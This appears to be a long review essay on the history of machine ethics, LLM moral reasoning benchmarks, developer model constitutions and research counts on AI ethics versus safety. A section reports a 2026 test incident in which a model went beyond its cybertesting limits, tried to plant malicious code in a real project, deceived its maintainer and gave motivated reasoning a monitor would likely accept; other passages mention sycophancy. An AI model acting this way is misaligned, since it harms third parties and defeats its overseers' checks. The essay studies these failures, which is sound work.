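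### Accountability for AI agents

AI agents in offices and hospitals can also act quickly, often with nobody approving each step. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that agents make the responsibility gap worse because they act faster than people can intervene and because the law is based on the assumption that humans make decisions one after another. They also criticise the European Union for postponing parts of its AI Act and withdrawing a proposed AI liability law.

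The word "autonomous" is part of the problem. Engineers use it for a system that works without instructions at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for someone who can adopt moral principles. Medsker and Virmani think confusing the two meanings lets companies blame the machine. If an agent deletes a company's database, someone gave it permission to do so, and other people trained it and decided to use it.

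This example suggests that "vacuum" is too strong a word. A company can record who granted each permission and make that person, or a named director, answer for the result. Assigning responsibility is much harder when agents from several companies affect each other and each behaves as its owner intended.

Requiring a person to approve every action would recreate the sepsis alarm problem, since someone who receives hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. It seems better to require approval only for irreversible actions and to make fewer actions irreversible. For instance, if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the owner can recover them even if nobody was paying attention when the agent deleted them.

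### What a good test would look like

Shields and output filters have measured benefits, but mostly in simulations and on test prompts. The sepsis warning sent to a pharmacist helped real patients at one hospital. New York required audits, and many governments required human oversight, without first showing that either measure would protect anyone.

A good test of a guardrail compares the whole system, including the people in it, with what would happen otherwise. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening in which an AI system first estimated the risk. In the AI group, usually one radiologist read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and required 44 per cent fewer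 readings, without a significant rise in false alarms. The trial showed that human review, which served as the guardrail, worked when it was concentrated on the riskiest cases.

A trial like this shows how people and software perform together on average, but not whether the radiologists would notice if the software developed a fault. Researchers would need to test that separately by planting errors in practice cases, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and giving radiologists no more time than they have at work. Someone other than the developer should run both tests and decide beforehand what result would count as failure.

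New York could test its audits in a similar way. The city could randomly choose some employers for a thorough inspection, then send all employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity. If the inspected employers treated the pairs no more equally than the rest did, the city would know the inspections had not worked.

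## Have language models revived the original aim?

Guardrails limit what a model can do, but the companies that build language models also want a model to behave well when no limit applies. This is close to the original aim of machine ethics, and training on text already gives models much of the moral knowledge it requires. A current chatbot can discuss the Andersons' patient who refuses an antibiotic, including whether a rumour has misled the patient, and suggest what the nurse might say, without anyone giving it a list of duties or scoring the case by hand. It is much less certain that this knowledge controls what a model does.

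### How models learned to give moral judgements

A language model first learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes advice columns, novels, court judgments and moral philosophy, so a model can't predict it well without learning a lot about what people condemn and what they excuse.

The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, was an early attempt to measure this knowledge. It has more than 130,000 items about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. A model might have to judge whether "the shop was closed" is a reasonable excuse for not buying milk. Some models now do very well on such tests. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that GPT-5 picked the better of two actions in 98.8 per cent of cases from a similar dataset,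 though one of the two other models tested did no better than chance.

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people to give moral verdicts. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong. No rule-based machine had handled such variations so easily. But users soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research suggesting that Delphi's principles were those of liberal Westerners, who put personal autonomy above community. Delphi therefore had the weakness that Olson saw in bottom-up designs, since it could only report what certain people thought was right.

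Chatbot developers have since relied heavily on human feedback, the method Christiano and his colleagues used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A model can learn moral restraint this way, because people comparing two answers tend to reject one that is cruel or dangerous. It can also learn to please people, and may agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it, which researchers call sycophancy.

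Anthropic added written principles in 2022, in a method it called constitutional AI. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to compare further pairs of answers, replacing many of the human comparisons. This reverses the approach of the Andersons' MedEthEx, because it turns written principles into learned judgements that nobody can read, while MedEthEx turned experts' judgements into a written principle that a doctor could read.

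### Philosophers mark the models' reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that most only check whether a model agrees with people's verdicts on carefully prepared cases. A model could pass such a test by remembering similar cases.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, scored models' reasoning instead. They collected 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked, or whether a research agent may bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid. They weighted each item from −3 to +3. An AI judge then used the rubrics to score models' reasoning on half of the dilemmas.

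On average, the 14 models satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing one consideration against another. One model, for instance, did not identify the risk that pupils who depend on an AI chess tutor might think less for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and skill in mathematics or programming did not predict the results.

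The models' modest scores may be due partly to the rubric. In a check on 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts tried to write high-quality answers, which averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, pursued this suspicion by giving models the philosophers' own task. Each model wrote a rubric for 100 of the dilemmas, and an AI judge checked how much of the human rubric it covered:

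| Model | Human considerations covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently list far more considerations than they mention in an ordinary answer. Leaving some out is reasonable, since someone asked for advice should pick out what matters instead of listing everything. But the small models did almost as well as the large ones, and one of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing considerations may be easy, or the judge may have been lenient. Being able to list the considerations is also not enough to give good advice.

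Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human rubrics. Many criteria combined two demands or required a point to be made in a particular way, although the philosophers had been instructed to avoid this. An AI model flagged 44 per cent of the criteria as too narrow and rewrote them, and a second model checked the changes. The average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of this increase is probably deserved, but the rewritten test hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4. The rewriting may have removed difficult demands along with unfair ones. The models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many original points as the humans' did, but nearly half of the extra points concerned practical wisdom or presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Humans and models had about the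 same number of points on consequences.

The reanalysis therefore gives more reason to doubt *MoReBench*'s low scores than to believe the models are competent. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion similarly. They claim that models can identify and weigh considerations in structured dilemmas, but leave open whether the models would notice what matters in messier situations or reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

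### Do the right reasons produce the answers?

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues discussed this gap in a Nature paper in February 2026. They distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers for whatever reason. UAB Reporter (2026) quotes co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, as saying, "You can perform well but not understand". A model's training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer to one of these dilemmas is weak evidence of competence.

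They propose changing the details of a case to see which ones affect the answer. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgement when the party is added but not when the day changes.

Models often fail tests of this kind. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. According to Zhu and Lazar, a 2026 study by Shaw and others found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

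*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary tests miss this weakness. They mostly use prepared scenarios that point out the moral features, and rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. In the study, models generally reasoned better on such scenarios than people without training in ethics, but several did worse than those people when the researchers hid the moral features among irrelevant details. A real ward or office is more like the second test, and a model that has to be told which facts matter still depends on some of the help that MedEthEx needed.

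Alternatively, the models may have learned how moral arguments sound. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to classify more than 600 answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles. The judges placed 86 per cent of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of people's reasoning. Kasat and colleagues think training has taught the models the language of mature moral thought without the development behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

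The high stages alone do not show this. A model trained on a great deal of philosophy might argue from principles without first going through the stage where a child obeys for fear of punishment, and all six dilemmas were classics, including the trolley problem. The models' choices are better evidence. Most models chose actions that broadly matched their arguments, but some argued from principles and then chose what Kohlberg would have expected from someone at a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained to reason at length.

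A language model's answers may not rest on a single ethical theory. Huang and colleagues asked models to reason in four steps and used an AI judge to identify the main ethical theory in each. The main theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Models whose reasoning changed direction were somewhat easier to talk out of their answers, but making models keep to a single theory reduced their agreement with the accepted answers from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. This counts against trying to improve a language model by giving it one moral theory to follow, as top-down designers had planned to do with earlier machines.

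### Three companies' instructions to their models

Developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave, and have had to decide how far to trust this learned judgement. Anthropic trusts it most, and the January 2026 version of the constitution for its model Claude mostly describes good values and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to argue away, but says they fail in situations nobody foresaw. It also worries that a model can learn the wrong lesson from a rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this is no use to the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The worry is plausible, since training a model on insecure code changed its behaviour on quite different subjects.

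OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times, relies more on ranking instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the business that built the product, then the user's. If a tutoring company tells the model not to hand out answers, a pupil can't override that instruction. Some rules are fixed, but many are defaults that businesses or users may change.

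Microsoft's draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, goes furthest towards human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

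These approaches differ less when a model has to act. Suppose an agent sorting a drug company's files finds signs that the company concealed deaths in a trial. Anthropic's constitution would let the agent raise the matter with the people it works for and refuse to continue, but for now it largely rules out reporting the company to outsiders without permission. The Model Spec tells the model not to make itself an enforcer of the law or morality. Microsoft's ranking also suggests leaving the decision to people. So even Anthropic lets its model use moral judgement mainly to decide what to say and what to refuse.

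All three documents are hybrids in the old sense, so each developer has to decide whether a rule or the model's learned judgement takes precedence. Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill very many people. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical views for now, in case its training has given it bad ones. Otherwise, the constitution is closer to virtue ethics, because it describes a good and wise character and relies on that character for most decisions. No machine in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey had used virtue ethics alone.

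But a model learns these rules through the same kind of training as everything else, whereas the constraints in Arkin's governor were separate from the system they limited. The model may therefore fail to follow its rules, so a company still needs guardrails. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, doubts that a rule-based supervisor would solve the problem, because the model might learn to satisfy the supervisor without behaving any better. That is a real danger if developers use the supervisor's verdicts in training, but much less of one if the supervisor only blocks actions.

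Another concern is that Anthropic wrote the documents itself. *Governing AI through character*, a critique of Anthropic's public texts, uses "moral compression" to mean reducing people's varied moral disagreements to a short list of principles or traits that a company can train and test. Anthropic permits Claude some kinds of disagreement, such as refusing a harmful request, and classifies others as misalignment. Someone has to draw that line, and letting the model draw it would probably be more dangerous. But the critique is right that a company's moral choices can be hard to see once they appear as features of a model's character.

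### The UK incident of July 2026

An incident in Britain is the best available test of whether a model's judgement governs its conduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and deceived the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world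 harm resulted.

The model had described its targets as part of the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the situation in a simulation. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

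After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This last result bears on the choice between judgement and rules. The model never stopped in response to sixteen facts from which it could have worked out that it should, but a plain instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Even the instruction was not reliable enough for an action that could damage other people's computers.

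The model often reasoned poorly during the attacks. For example, it concluded that the software project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, arriving at whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. In many other runs, it did not consider possible harm.

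Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result therefore does not count against Anthropic's approach in particular. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

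One reason for caution is that the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models instead of six. Another reason is that the replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was correct, and it may simply have accepted the summary as true when asked directly. This explanation is weaker for the original incident, which took place on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues think the models' training may carry over to direct questions better than to long and difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about the training needed to check this.

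Like Mythos 5, people do things that they would condemn if a friend asked for advice. But a person usually has colleagues who may object and a reason to fear being caught. An agent can work for hours without anybody reading its reasoning, and a monitor that does read it may accept its excuses. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

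### Are these models explicit ethical agents?

Moor's explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to choose its actions. Language models probably meet the first condition. Huang and colleagues used the activity at particular layers of two open models to partly predict which ethical theories the models were drawing on. Their predictions were 17 to 22 per cent better than predictions based only on the position of the step. The considerations are therefore present in some form inside the network as well as in its answers, although nobody can read them directly.

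The second condition is harder to meet. When a model advises a nurse or refuses a request, the answer is the action, and moral considerations often seem to shape it. In the replays of the July incident, the model could state the relevant consideration when asked and yet act against it. If implicit and explicit agents can differ by degree, the same model may be an explicit agent in conversation and hardly one during a long programming task. It is not a full ethical agent in either case, since there is no good evidence that it has the consciousness and free will Moor required.

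Brophy would set Moor's question aside. He thinks the old criteria for artificial moral agents assumed that people could inspect a machine's workings, and that a model now need only reliably behave as a moral person would, give satisfactory reasons and accept correction. The practical advantage is that an employer can test behaviour without settling what a model understands. But Brophy illustrates the standard with ChatGPT-4o's answers to imaginary problems facing a driverless bus, and the British replays show how little such answers may reveal about conduct. To apply the standard properly, a tester would have to put the model in charge of a simulated bus for a whole shift, with a timetable to keep, and see what it did when a passenger fell ill.

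Language models have revived the aim of building explicit ethical agents and have come closer to it than any earlier machine. At least one leading company now tries to train a general moral character into a product that millions of people use, while the researchers who met in Manchester in November still prefer principles they can write down and verify. The two groups need each other more than they did when machines had little moral knowledge. A learned model can recognise that the person maintaining a piece of software is real and would be harmed, which it could not have learned from any list of rules, but it may need a separate check to make it act on that knowledge.

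## Does the three-stage account hold?

The three-stage account implies that work on explicit ethical agents declined after 2016 and that later researchers took up the same questions. Several groups have counted papers on AI and ethics, but they did not count machine ethics separately, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Counts from before 2020

*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) searched for words such as "ethics", "moral", "privacy" and "accountability" in the titles of 110,108 papers that leading AI, robotics and computing conferences and journals published between 1981 and 2017. At six large AI and robotics conferences, it found 13 matches in 2015, 20 in 2016 and 24 in 2017. This fits a change around 2016, but the numbers are tiny, and at AAAI's own conference such words were slightly more common in 2011 than in 2016.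 The search left out "fairness" and "safety", so it missed much of the research on specific problems. A later count by researchers at the same Brazilian university, in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), also shows a clear rise since 2015 from a very low level.

Prates and colleagues did not count workshops and smaller meetings, such as the 2005 symposium on machine ethics. Their figures suggest that most AI researchers never went through a theoretical stage, because ethics had hardly ever appeared in the main programmes of their conferences.

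Searches of wider databases show a similar pattern. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, found 4,375 records up to October 2020, with slow growth before 2013 and a sudden rise after 2016. Each record had to contain "artificial intelligence" or "big data" as well as an ethical term. The search would therefore miss a paper on machine ethics that used neither phrase, and part of the rise may only show that the two phrases became fashionable.

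In *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Chuang, Chang and colleagues (2022) found 147 papers from the 1990s, 453 from the 2000s and 720 from the 2010s. On these figures, the literature grew faster in the 2000s, the decade of theory, than in the 2010s. But the most cited paper they collected was from a surgery journal, so their search evidently returned a lot of unrelated work.

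These counts support the claim that interest in AI ethics surged after about 2016. Neither the counts nor the dates of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey show that machine ethics declined.

Research on trust, which the account places in the third stage, is roughly as old as the theoretical stage it is meant to follow. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviews studies going back to about 2000.

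Even the choice of these three stages is open to dispute. *AI Ethics* (2024) also divides two decades of literature into three phases, but its phases are incubation, giving AI human-like attributes, and designing AI around human needs.

### Two studies of recent conferences

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 216 terms from AI safety or AI ethics, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

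*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model from the start. The model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. A second round kept only the ethics and safety papers in which that concern was at least as important as the paper's other goals, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety overtook it by 69 papers in 2025.

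Roytburg and Miller found the two fields almost equal in size, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many papers on ethics as on safety, mainly because they defined safety differently. Roytburg and Miller included robustness and explainability of all kinds. Silva and Oduro included only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control, because frontier developers define safety this way. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data, but their first round of sorting had put only 27 per cent of these under safety. It had put 81 per cent of the matching ethics papers under ethics.

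The narrow definition probably also explains some of the thirteenfold rise in safety's share. Silva and Oduro count research on fooling an image classifier as reliability, but research on fooling a language model as safety. When researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, the same kind of work would have moved from reliability to safety.

Both studies begin in 2020, so neither can confirm the earlier stages. Roytburg and Miller also put "machine ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "trustworthy AI" on their list of ethics terms, so work from all three stages falls into one category.

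In Silva and Oduro's data, fairness stayed near 40 per cent of ethics papers at these conferences after 2020, while accountability, law and auditing together made up only 13 per cent. A move from specific problems to trust and risk management should have reduced fairness's share, which suggests that no such move happened there. The turn to risk management seems to have taken place mainly in companies, standards bodies and parliaments.

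### How separate are ethics and safety?

Roytburg and Miller also examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. But just over half of these authors had used terms from both fields, so the camps are less distinct than that figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Their detailed results cover authors instead, and the best-connected 5 per cent of these lie on 88 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86 per cent, so the concentration arises mostly because a few people have a great many co-authors.

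Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers discuss. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model judge how seriously each one dealt with the other field. About 95 per cent did not engage with it in any depth. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other side, most of them on ethics. The quarrel between the fields is well known, but in their research they mostly ignore each other. (The model and the human checkers often disagreed at first, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

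Papers that engaged closely with the other field, whether to attack it or to work with it, were about three times as likely as the rest to deal with moral reasoning. Some used a safety method, such as training a model on written principles, to examine whose values the model should have. Others denied that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into one target. These are old questions in machine ethics, so the account is partly right that later researchers took them up, though only in a small minority of papers.

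### Why attention moved

Technical change probably explains the most. Systems that learn from data raised problems that systems with written rules did not, and language models then changed what safety researchers worked on. Between 2020 and 2025, work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew from 18 to 60 per cent of safety papers, while work on abstract theories of agents fell from 18 to 1 per cent. Safety research grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots became popular. But new technology was not enough by itself. Prates and colleagues found that terms such as "deep learning" were already spreading in the early 2010s, without a matching rise in words about ethics.

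Public scandals may have been the missing cause. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) covers 150 incidents between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number peaked in 2016, the year of ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, then fell until 2019 and reached a new high in 2020. This timing is consistent with scandals prompting research, but interest in AI ethics could also have raised the number of reported incidents, because journalists find more failures when they look for them. Research also kept growing while the number of incidents fell.

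The two main AI ethics conferences both began in 2018, which made it easier to publish on fairness and build a career in it. They can't explain everything, since about two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, and people also start conferences because they are already interested in the subject.

Regulation explains the move to risk management better than it explains the earlier research on bias, because the European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021. *Responsible AI* (2024) suggests an intermediate step, when people had principles for what AI should do and wanted a practical plan for following them. A law with fines gives companies a much stronger reason to follow such a plan.

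Money and companies' interests are the hardest causes to assess. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety became dominant through political and financial influence. This is plausible, since developers and government institutes help decide which risks researchers measure, and a company that sells a chatbot has its own reasons to fund research on controlling its behavior. However, Silva and Oduro's evidence is a count of papers and doesn't include data on grants or salaries.

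Practical limits may also affect which methods researchers choose. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who named a lack of time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles to research with people. Running a model on a benchmark is usually cheaper. This may help explain why 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1 per cent studied people. However, 69 per cent of ethics papers also relied on automated metrics.

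### The dispute over present harms

Critics of AI safety argue that its concern with future catastrophes diverts money, talent and political attention from people AI already harms. Silva and Oduro found that 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

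They interpret these results through the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, a harm counts as a catastrophe if it would reach him and as "bias" if it falls on other people. They also point out that most frontier safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that disadvantaged Black users in housing or employment would not trigger any safeguard, however many people it affected.

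Part of the result follows from their definitions, because they told the language model to put most research on social bias under ethics. They recognised this and also checked the wording of abstracts, independently of how the model had sorted the papers. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included research showing that toxic-language filters, a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English.

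This is good evidence that the two fields describe harm differently, but weaker evidence that safety researchers neglect people. A researcher may write an abstract about detecting deception in a model without mentioning the patients or customers the work could protect.

The counts also don't show that safety drove ethics out of research. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and roughly kept their overall share, though their share fell at the general conferences. Few safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Researchers publish much of their safety work outside conferences, so the true share of safety work about catastrophe may be higher. If concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms, it probably did so in politics and funding,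 which these studies did not measure.

Some safety advocates reply that the larger danger should come first. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that extinction is not a distant prospect and that other problems would no longer matter if it happened. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than discrimination. This is a strong argument for working to prevent extinction if the risk is substantial and research can reduce it, but it does not justify leaving discrimination out of a safety framework, because a company can have triggers for both.

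A framework can evidently include a trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", under which such cases go to an ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes. These examples weaken one possible defence of the frameworks, which is that thresholds suit dangers that appear only when a model becomes powerful enough, while even a simple credit score can discriminate, and other laws deal with that.

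Another complaint from the technical side is that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. Some are, but anyone could calculate the error rates in the COMPAS debate.

The two sides have more in common than the dispute suggests. For example, both study distribution shift. Safety researchers usually ask how much worse a system performs in new conditions, and ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. A hospital using the system needs to know both. Bo and colleagues report that safety research has broadened in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and on whole systems. Most of their respondents came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they may be more open to each other's methods than other researchers in their fields.

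### One line or several branches?

A branching history fits this evidence better than a single sequence. *AI Ethics Throughout the Years* treats machine ethics, surveys of people's moral preferences, and principles for companies as parallel kinds of work. It also gives early examples of concerns that the three-stage account places later. In his 1960 reply to Wiener, Samuel conceded that machines of the "neural net" type might be an exception to his argument, because nobody would know their internal connections and their behaviour could be unpredictable. A 1973 forecasting study covered privacy, job losses, and the question of when a robot might wreck a car to avoid killing an animal.

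On a branching account, each line of work has its own beginning and continues after the next one starts:

| Line of work | Early example | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that reason about ethics | The 2005 symposium | The 2026 workshop in Manchester |
| Harms from systems in use | Debates in the 1980s and 1990s about who answers for software that gives expert advice | Fairness research, about 40% of ethics papers |
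| Control of powerful machines | Wiener's warning in 1960 | 6.4% of conference papers in 2025 |
| Trust and risk management | Experiments on trust from about 2000, and bank guidance in 2011 | Article 9 of the EU's AI Act |

The three-stage account still describes fairly well which subject received the most public and official attention at each time. But it wrongly implies that one group of researchers finished with a subject and moved on to the next. Some researchers did move. Luciano Floridi wrote about the morality of artificial agents in 2004 and helped to draw up principles for AI in 2018, and Alan Winfield built ethical robots before recommending that designers settle for implicit ethical agents. However, Louise Dennis and others kept working on explicit ethical agents.

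A branching account has its own weakness, since almost any history can be described as a set of branches. Testing it properly would require tracing researchers' careers as well as their papers. If most of the early researchers on fairness and risk had previously published on machine ethics, the single-line account would be much more plausible than it is now. If they came from statistics, law and safety engineering, the later fields developed alongside machine ethics rather than out of it.
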